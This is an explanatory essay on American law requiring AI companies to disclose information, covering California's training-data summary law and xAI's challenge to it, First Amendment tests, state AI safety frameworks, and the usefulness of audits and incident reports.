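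The FTC can sometimes act against a company that has broken no promise of its own. CartManager, which supplied shopping-cart software to online stores, secretly rented out lists of the stores' customers. It had no privacy policy of its own, but the stores had promised not to sell the data. In 2005 the FTC argued that CartManager had acted unfairly by violating the stores' policies, so the agency's case still relied on a published promise.

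Enforcement is also limited because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Flo paid the agency nothing. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 largely because it had violated an earlier settlement. A company that expects no fine for a first offense has less reason to check its policy against its practices.

A legislature could fix both problems with a narrower notice and a penalty for the first false answer. It could require every chatbot company to answer a few yes-or-no questions, starting with whether it trains models on customers' conversations unless they object. The company would lose some freedom to choose its words, but Zauderer review should still apply because the answer would be a fact about its own service. Companies could no longer give vague answers such as "may share information with partners," and journalists could compare the answers in a table.

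## Public summaries of AI training data

California already requires AI developers to say whether their training data includes personal information. That is one item in AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. The developer of any generative AI system that Californians can use, free or paid, must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must cover:

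1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. The number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers
4. The types of data points
5. Whether the datasets contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
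8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. Whether the developer cleaned or otherwise processed them, and why
10. The period of collection, and whether it is continuing
11. The dates when the developer first used them
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

Six of the twelve items begin with "whether," and a developer could arguably answer five of those with one word. The law sets no minimum length for the rest.

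According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law covers releases since January 2022 and makes no exception for small companies. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies an existing system. If the shoe shop trains a purchased model further on its old customer chats, and this materially changes how Emma performs, the shop may have to post a summary too. The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or solely to operate aircraft, as well as defense or national security systems available only to federal agencies.

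AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the unfair competition law. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that, as of January 2026, the attorney general had not explained how detailed a summary must be.

### xAI's suit

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime."

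xAI also posted a short summary of its training data. Its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) described posting the summary as a precaution, and said that the summary revealed no trade secrets and that California might find it insufficient. The summary is part of a document called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, where few people curious about Grok's training data would think to look. Since xAI had posted something without revealing trade secrets, the case became largely about how much more the state could demand. California didn't settle that question. According to *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026), xAI was still complaining the day before the ruling that the state had not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law.

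Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026, and later paused the case while xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and that the court had not ruled by November 28. It appears not to have ruled in early December either, so the law remains in force.

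### Why the judge treated the summary as commercial speech

Although a summary of training data doesn't propose a sale, Bernal relied on Ninth Circuit decisions that treat a required statement as commercial if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. A buyer can use the summary to choose between companies' models. One of Bernal's main precedents upheld Oregon's price-reporting rules for drug companies. The Supreme Court may review that ruling, so his reasoning could lose some support.

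xAI argued that the law was really about politics, because a legislative analysis spoke of data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and the state wanted to influence what models say by exposing what goes into them. Bernal replied that the phrase came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulates a model's output. Someone might want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data before relying on it for medical questions. Others might avoid a model because they suspect political bias in its sources, but he thought consumers were entitled to consider that as well.

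### Why he used Central Hudson

Bernal said he might be inclined to find that the summary met the conditions for Zauderer review. He applied the Central Hudson test anyway because the Supreme Court has made only limited use of Zauderer outside misleading advertising.

That choice is hard to reconcile with the precedents that bind him. In the Berkeley cell phone case, the Ninth Circuit held that Zauderer review is not limited to preventing deception. A trial judge in California has to follow that holding even if he expects the Supreme Court to take a narrower view.

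Under the Central Hudson test, California needed a substantial interest, and Bernal warned that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally too weak. The Second Circuit had said much the same about Vermont's milk labels. Somebody is curious about almost every fact a company could publish, so an interest in satisfying curiosity would justify almost any disclosure, and it wouldn't help the state answer Judge Forrest's question.

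Bernal thought California might be able to show something more. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he said later evidence might show the summaries have little value for important decisions, or that the law requires more than it needs to. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes his conclusion that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown the likelihood of success that a preliminary injunction requires.

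### Trade secrets and vagueness

xAI also relied on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can count as property. xAI gave the example of legal data. Every developer might collect opinions from the courts' own websites, but one that also found a less obvious source could train a better legal model, and would lose that advantage if it had to name the source. The company started work in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, so it could say that it had expected to keep its sources secret.

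The judge didn't rule out such a claim, but xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals." The claim would be stronger if California demanded the names of datasets. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled against a Massachusetts law that could have led to each cigarette brand's ingredients being published, because publication would have destroyed the makers' trade secrets. AB 2013 has no procedure for withholding trade secrets, but Sokhansanj notes that a later California law on AI safety lets developers redact them.

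xAI argued that the law was vague, saying it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages, or what counts as a "dataset." Bernal answered that the twelve topics give enough guidance for now, and that the company had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without trouble.

### The best arguments on appeal

xAI's best argument concerns the burden of proof. Under the Central Hudson test, the state has to justify its law. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI says that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had asserted, and that the judge accepted it was insufficient but ruled for the state because better evidence might turn up later. If the state bears the burden, a lack of evidence should count against the state. California can respond that common sense is enough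 at this stage, as it was for the link between advertising and electricity use in the original Central Hudson case.

The company also asks the court to apply strict scrutiny, citing NIFLA and the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It argues that the exemptions for aviation, security and defense favor some viewpoints over others. This argument is weak because exempting software that flies aircraft doesn't favor any viewpoint.

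California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech," as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, makes this argument most fully and compares the summary to an ingredient label. The brief argues that this case differs from those in which the state wrote a misleading warning, because xAI writes its own summary and can add any explanation. It also argues that "bias" is often a technical fault with no political content, as when a traffic model predicts Sundays badly because its developer trained it only on weekday commutes.

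Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that also favors relaxed review, arguing that such laws help users make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens." The reference to citizens may not help California much, because a court that thinks of the readers as citizens is less likely to see the summary as commercial speech.

xAI's own filings help the state. The company told the trial judge that models "are only as good as their training," which in turn depends on the data. If so, a buyer has a reason to care about the data. xAI replies that buyers can judge quality more directly from a model's performance, and that only rivals have the expertise to use facts about datasets.

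California will probably win this appeal, because the Ninth Circuit's precedents on factual product disclosures favor it and xAI has not shown what it would lose. But which test the court applies may matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that strict scrutiny would endanger nearly any disclosure law, and that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds to sue and delay such laws.

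### What a reader learns from the postings

OpenAI's summary groups its training data into broad categories: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to the summary, collection began around 2018. Popular AI reports that xAI's summary also uses broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material. Anthropic has posted a summary too, and Sokhansanj describes it and OpenAI's as general, "OpenAI's particularly so." The reports Anthropic publishes with new models list public web pages, data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who gave permission, and synthetic data.

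A person choosing between these companies' chatbots therefore learns that they were all trained on data from the public internet and similar added sources. Asking whether the data includes copyrighted text or personal information doesn't help much either, because the honest answer to both questions is yes for any large chatbot trained on the open web. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on her drawings may learn when xAI collected data, but the law doesn't clearly entitle her to a list of works.

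Developers could disclose much more. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has published the full training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model listed seven sources and the share of training that came from each, from 67 percent for a large web crawl to 2 percent for a question-and-answer site.

One source on that list was Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors who sued Meta that July quoted the paper in their complaint. The journalist Alex Reisner then identified more than 170,000 of the books in the collection for The Atlantic, which built a tool that let authors search for their own. In its paper on Llama 2, also released that July, Meta described the training data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources." Developers have a strong reason to be vague if a specific answer can become evidence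 in a lawsuit, and AB 2013 does little to counter it.

### Transparency scores and model cards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
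| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint project), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | IBM, 95 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 each |

Part of the fall in 2025 is due to new indicators and a different group of companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The 2025 edition came out before AB 2013 took effect, so it can't be used to judge whether the law has helped. No newer edition appears to be out.

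IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers want to know where the training data came from, so it may gain more from disclosure than a company that sells chatbots to the public.

xAI says that its model cards serve consumers better than a list of inputs. A model card is a short report on an AI model's uses, limits and test results, an idea that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. xAI points out that its cards report tests for political bias, for example. But developers choose what to put in a model card, and many leave out the unflattering parts. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) examined about 75,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that 44 percent had a card. Of those cards, about three-quarters had a section on training, but only about 17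 percent covered the model's limitations and 15 percent its evaluation.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models then rose moderately. This is some evidence that documentation affects choice, but people who download models from Hugging Face are mostly developers, who know what a dataset is and can switch models in minutes.

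Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the license for over 70 percent of them and often gave the wrong license for the others. A developer that relies on those sites could unknowingly give false answers to items 5 and 6.

### Whether facts about training data change users' minds

Cheng Chen and S. Shyam Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a prototype AI system that classified images, along with information on how carefully people had labeled its training data. Participants who saw high-quality labeling thought the data was more credible, and this increased their trust in the system. The effect disappeared when the system's performance showed racial bias.

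In 2025, Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang showed people examples of the training data itself. Their three experiments, with 769 participants, involved a system meant to recognize emotions in faces. In one version, most of the happy faces in its training data were white and most of the unhappy ones were Black. Most participants didn't notice anything wrong. They were more likely to see bias when the system performed badly on Black faces.

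These results partly support xAI. People judged the systems more by what they did than by what went into them, and they missed a serious flaw in data they were shown. An AB 2013 summary would show them much less. But the first experiment contradicts the claim that such facts mean nothing to users, because a plain statement about quality changed their trust. In a small 2021 study, Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt likewise found that explanations of training data could affect how people judged a system's fairness and trustworthiness.

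No published experiment appears to have tested an actual AB 2013 summary. California could commission such an experiment inexpensively by asking people to choose between two chatbots for a task. One group would see the summaries, a second would not, and ideally a third would see an expert's rating based on the summaries. Privacy ratings changed where people shopped, although almost nobody reads privacy policies, and ratings of training data may work the same way.

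### The European template

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission supplies a template, which is more specific than California's list:

| Subject | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
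|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Sources or owners, at a high level | Names of the large ones |
| Scraped websites | No separate rule | The top 10 percent of domains by amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Whether the provider has licenses from rights holders, and for which types of content |
| Copyright opt-outs | Nothing | How the provider respects them |
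| Illegal content | Nothing specific | How the provider removes it |

A developer that scraped 500,000 domains would have to name about 50,000 of them. An illustrator who posts her work on a large art site could probably find that site on the list. If she posts only on her own small website, it would probably be missing, even if the developer had copied every drawing on it.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act says the summaries should help parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. The Commission therefore doesn't need to show that anyone uses the summaries' lists of domains to choose a chatbot. The Commission also limits what providers must reveal about private datasets, to protect trade secrets.

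### Who the summaries are for

Businesses are the customers most likely to read an AB 2013 summary. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology mention financial advisers who worry that a model was trained on inside information, and companies that could be liable for copyright infringement or for breaking health privacy rules. These buyers are consumers in the legal sense, so they fit California's defense well. But a hospital can't assess its legal risk from the phrase "third-party data." It has to ask the developer and write the answer into a contract, which large customers can already do.

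Most other readers are likely to be intermediaries. CAIDP, which supports the law, says in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that reporters and researchers rely on such disclosures to assess risks. In a brief that AI researchers joined, CAIDP warns that secret training data can hide "benchmark contamination" (quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)), which happens when a model's score is inflated because it trained on the questions later used to test it. A researcher who discovers this can warn buyers who would otherwise rely on the score.

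Researchers have also used information about training data to protect people who never saw that information. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of confirmed images of child sexual abuse through links in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of image links that developers had used to train image generators. Its owners took it offline and later released a cleaned version. Thiel could do this because the collection was public and developers had disclosed that they used it. He would not have known where to look if they had disclosed only that they used "publicly available images".

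Rights holders have had to sue to get most of their details about training data. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a 2026 copyright case in which Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year span as training material. The judge said that such a small number "seems rather fanciful to me."

If the Ninth Circuit applies Zauderer review, it shouldn't matter much that the summaries' main readers are intermediaries such as researchers. Central Hudson requires a more direct link to the state's interest than Zauderer does. But a researcher who exposes an inflated test score still helps buyers choose, and the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's drug-price rules even though the companies reported to a state agency rather than to patients. So California can defend informing consumers through intermediaries as consumer protection.

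An illustrator looking for her drawings is different, because she may never buy anything from xAI. Helping her enforce her copyright is a respectable purpose, and the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brief cites a legislative analysis that mentions copyright as well as privacy. But under the Central Hudson test, judges consider the interests the state puts forward, and xAI says that in the trial court California relied only on its interest in informing consumers. A disclosure meant for people who aren't customers is also harder to call commercial speech.

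The attorney general could make the summaries more useful to all of these readers by insisting that developers name their datasets. Researchers could then check the datasets for illegal images or test questions, and California would have better evidence that the law works. But xAI could also then identify a specific trade secret it would lose, which it has not done so far.

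## Reports in which companies assess their own risks

Some laws make companies report what could go wrong with their products and how they are dealing with it, whereas a summary of training data describes what a developer has already done. If a state required such a report on the shoe shop's bot, Emma, the report might include a fact (the number of complaints about Emma last year), an existing policy (the shop's rule for transferring angry customers to a person) and a judgment (whether Emma could harm vulnerable shoppers). Courts have mostly accepted requirements to report facts and blocked requirements to report judgments. They disagree about policies, because a company that describes its policy on a contested subject may also be revealing its opinion.

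### Four rulings on company reports

California's AB 587 made large social media companies report twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech, because a platform that says whether it counts the rhetoric of campus protests as hate speech is taking a position on a political question (extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). When California called the law a mere transparency measure, the judges asked, "transparency into what?" They also rejected the argument that a report is commercial because customers might use it, since that would let a state make a company disclose its managers' political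 affiliations. California settled, and since March 2025 a final judgment has permanently barred it from enforcing these parts of the law, according to Frankfurt Kurnit.

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act covers the same subjects, but on August 26, 2026, Judge John Cronan of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed X's challenge to it. Stempel (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X*, reported that Cronan applied Zauderer review and found the reports reasonably related to helping people make informed choices about social media. Cronan reasoned that a moderation policy is part of what a platform offers its users and does not stop being commercial speech "merely because it alludes to a matter of public debate". Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the result would be different if the state also demanded the reasons for the policy. No appeals court appears to have reviewed the decision,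 so New York can enforce the act.

The New York case, *X Corp. v. James*, is hard to reconcile with the California ruling. Cronan's approach makes more sense for a user who wants to know what will get her banned, and the Ninth Circuit's for a platform that has never used the state's categories and must now sort its rules into them.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code required online businesses to assess, among other things, whether a product could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", and to plan how to reduce the risk. The state gave the example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more on the subject. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit said a company cannot assess that risk without first deciding which material about eating disorders is harmful. The court applied strict scrutiny and found milder options,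 such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary content filters. But it added that a duty to measure and disclose other types of risk "might not create a problem", and it left open whether California could require reports on features that prolong use or on the collection of sensitive data. The reporting duty remained blocked after a second ruling in March 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* (2026).

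The Ninth Circuit drew the clearest line so far between reporting facts and predicting risks in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026. California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The judges let California collect figures on companies' own emissions and those from the energy they buy, treating the figures as commercial speech because they concern a company's own operations and matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's observation that no company had to "endorse the State's climate-policy positions". The risk report failed strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves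 Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that it would have required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should influence their strategy.

The state also lost on a requirement that called only for numbers. SB 253 would have made companies report "Scope 3" emissions from their suppliers, customers and other parties they don't control. The court held that these figures contain too little information about the reporting company to count as commercial speech. Companies would also have had to collect the figures from others or estimate them from industry averages. A requirement to report a number is therefore safest when the number describes the company's own conduct and the company can measure it.

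*Sanchez* is a preliminary ruling. The first emissions reports were due the day after the ruling, but the trial judge must still decide whether the emissions law can remain in effect without its Scope 3 requirement. If it can't, the whole law may be struck down. The deadline for asking the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case was around November 23, and no petition appears to have been reported.

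### The role of evidence in *Sanchez*

California won on direct emissions partly because it had evidence that mandatory reporting reduces them. The majority applied the Central Hudson test and, according to WilmerHale, credited research showing a reduction of about 7 to 8 percent. In 2021, Benedikt Downar and colleagues found an effect of about that size when they compared British companies that had to report their emissions with similar European companies that did not. California had no such evidence for Scope 3 emissions. It also failed to show that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people, so the court rejected its claim that it was preventing deception.

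For the climate-risk report, the judges suggested that the state could encourage voluntary disclosure instead. By January 2026, about 50 companies had filed voluntary reports on the state's docket, according to White & Case's *California climate disclosure laws* (2026). That is about 2 percent of the roughly 2,675 companies the law would have covered, an estimate from the opinion reported in The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Some companies publish climate reports elsewhere, and the state had offered no reward for filing, but the low share suggests that a voluntary system would leave out most companies unless the incentives were strong.

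### What California, New York and Illinois require of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin (2025). It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

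Sokhansanj and Arnold note that New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois law also requires published frameworks and, from 2028, annual independent audits of large developers.

| Duty | Where | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | California | Facts |
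| Publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing risks | California | Fact |
| Publish a safety framework | All three | Policy |
| Publish a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | California | Judgment, based partly on tests |
| Send the state a summary of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | California | Judgment |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | California, within 15 days; New York, within 72 hours | Mostly facts |
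| Undergo an annual audit | Illinois | An outsider's judgment |

The safety framework should be fairly easy to defend. A developer without one has to write it, so the law requires more than disclosing an existing policy. But the developer decides what the framework says, and it covers how the developer tests and secures its own product. A bank that builds its customer service on a model has a commercial reason to care about that testing and security. A developer could object, as X did, that the state chose the topics. But the topics in SB 53 include cybersecurity and testing, which are much less political than hate speech.

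The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is more vulnerable to a legal challenge. A developer would argue that it has to predict unlikely events and say whether its precautions are adequate, much like a company writing a climate-risk report. California could answer that the law concerns physical harm from the developer's own model, not speech by third parties, and defines that harm in deaths and dollars. It could also rely on the court's remark in *NetChoice* about other types of risk.

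Suppose a developer asks 20 people without scientific training to carry out a laboratory procedure with a model's help, and three succeed. The result is a fact about the product, but the conclusion that the model poses little risk of helping terrorists is a judgment, even if it is a sound one. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to write disclosure laws that require facts instead of judgments. A state could do this by requiring developers to publish which tests they ran, the scores and the safeguards they added, while making any conclusion optional. If a court blocks any part of SB 53, it will probably be the part that requires developers to state a conclusion about risk.

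No developer appears to have sued over SB 53's reporting duties. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and other large developers had already promised to publish frameworks. xAI challenged California's training-data law instead.

### Filing with the state instead of publishing

Some reports under SB 53 go only to the government. Large developers send the state their assessments of risks from internal use (ZwillGen, 2025), and incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services.

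Filing a report confidentially does not exempt it from First Amendment review. California argued in *NetChoice* that the reports it required on risks to children stayed confidential, but the Ninth Circuit said the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives the compelled statement. The court relied on the Supreme Court's 2021 decision against California's demand for charities' donor lists. It said confidentiality might show that the state had limited the burden on companies, but also made the reports less useful for informing the public.

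Filing a report confidentially with the government is still safer in some respects than publishing it. Filing protects trade secrets and keeps instructions for an attack away from attackers. The company also has less reason to complain that the state is making it criticize its own product to customers. Governments have long collected tax returns and accident reports without much First Amendment trouble, and an incident report resembles these. Confidentiality helps the summary of internal risks less than it helps the incident report, because the summary still requires the company to state an opinion.

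The drawback is that journalists, researchers and customers can't read what the company files. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the emergency office to publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents, starting in 2027.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Developers would have had to publish a statement on how they managed foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", and most businesses that used the systems would have had to assess those risks every year.

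xAI sued before the law took effect, arguing that it compelled speech and would make the company adopt the state's views on discrimination. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May 2026, before any ruling, the legislature replaced the contested provisions with narrower duties, mainly to tell people when an automated system plays a part in such a decision.

The new duties are easier to defend because they require companies to disclose facts, such as whether a bank used software to assess a loan application. An assessment of whether the software creates a risk of discrimination depends partly on what counts as discrimination, and people disagree about that.

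### Federal efforts to displace state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that aimed to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states. It required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

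An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department has to persuade a court to block the law, and an agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power. The Federal Communications Commission's power over AI developers is doubtful, because its main statute concerns communication by wire and radio.

Congress could settle the matter but has been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that a bipartisan group in the House has since introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for training data. As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have displaced SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, and New York has opened registration for the developers its law will cover.

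A federal rule requiring companies to publish risk assessments could face the same First Amendment challenge as a state rule, because the amendment limits Congress and federal agencies as much as it limits California.

### How complete and comparable the safety documents are

Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent, so even the highest-scoring framework lacked practices that competitors had included. The study rated the documents rather than the companies' conduct, so a careful company that writes little would score badly.

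Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) faced the same limit when they used public evidence to check whether 16 companies had kept voluntary promises to the White House. Eleven scored zero on protecting their models' weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. Some of the eleven may have had good security but preferred not to describe it.

The documents are also hard to compare. Anthropic has used "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI "High" and "Critical" capabilities, and Google DeepMind "Critical Capability Levels". Each company chooses its own thresholds and tests, so two models on the same side of their makers' thresholds may not be equally dangerous. Companies can also change their thresholds and promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 doesn't forbid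 such changes, but a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

A developer usually reports on an individual model in a model card or a longer version called a system card. Before SB 53, these were sometimes published late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, when many people were already using the model. California now requires developers to publish their report by the time they release the model. Missing information is a bigger problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks for users with little supervision. Leon Staufer and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that the developers of 25 had disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

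### What platform reports have shown

Social media companies have published similar reports for longer. Under a 2017 German law, platforms had to report how many complaints they received about illegal content. For the first half of 2018, YouTube reported about 215,000 items and Twitter about 265,000, but Facebook reported only 1,704. Facebook had made the complaint form required by the law hard to find, and it didn't count the complaints it handled under its own rules, which were most of them. Germany fined it €2 million for incomplete reporting. Readers who compared these numbers could have concluded that Facebook had far less illegal content than its competitors.

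A standard format only partly helps. The European Union requires large platforms to enter each moderation decision in a public database, with reasons chosen from set categories. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analyzed the 353 million records that eight platforms submitted in the first 100 days. Many were inconsistent, and X had the most discrepancies between its records and its own transparency reports. The researchers could find these problems only because they had two sets of figures to compare.

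The EU also makes the largest platforms publish yearly assessments of the risks they create for society, similar to the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *NetChoice*. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed the first round in 2025 and found that the platforms wrote much more about what users post than about their own design choices, and gave few figures that would let a reader judge whether their precautions worked. So far, then, the judgments that are hardest to compel under American law have not been very informative in Europe.

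### Who reads them

Nobody appears to have published a study of how many people read AI safety frameworks. The nearest comparison is the annual report that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which since 2005 has had to include a section on its main risks. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald (2017) found that investors requested the average company's annual report from the agency's website 28 times in total on the day of filing and the day after. That number is very low for documents that may concern billions of dollars, though investors can also get the reports elsewhere.

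Those who do read the reports seem to act on them. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks devoted more space to them, and that share prices reflected the information. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) found that markets reacted more strongly when companies described the risks specifically, for example by naming places and amounts. This is good evidence that companies' assessments of their own risks can be useful. But investors can lose money if they misread a company, so they have much more reason to study its reports than someone choosing a chatbot has to study a safety framework.

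Watchdog groups are the most active readers of AI frameworks. In February 2026 one of them, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. The group could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published a promise, but the promise was unclear enough for OpenAI to dispute the accusation, a weakness that privacy policies share.

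### What audits and incident reports add

Anka Reuel and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 183 later sources, many by academics and nonprofits. The outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and rigorously than the developers' reports did. But they couldn't find out for themselves where the training data came from or what the developer had spent, so their work complemented the developers' reports and could not replace them. An auditor with access to internal records could check some of these facts.

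Audits work badly when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a remedy with several hundred industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. Assessing an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, so a friendly auditor has even more room to err in the company's favor. Illinois could learn from the experiment before its audits begin in 2028.

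Companies can also avoid an audit if they decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits on the websites of only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the researchers couldn't tell, because employers decide whether their tools fall under the rule. A threshold based on revenue and computing power, like California's, gives companies less discretion over whether they are covered.

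An incident report describes something that has happened, so a company has less freedom to choose a flattering description, but it can still fail to file one. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14 percent of the incidents in which Medicare patients were harmed, often because they didn't think they had to report them. SB 53 may also produce few reports because most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun, which excludes many near misses. A broader definition would give the state earlier warning, and it would add little First Amendment risk as long as developers only had to say what their model did.
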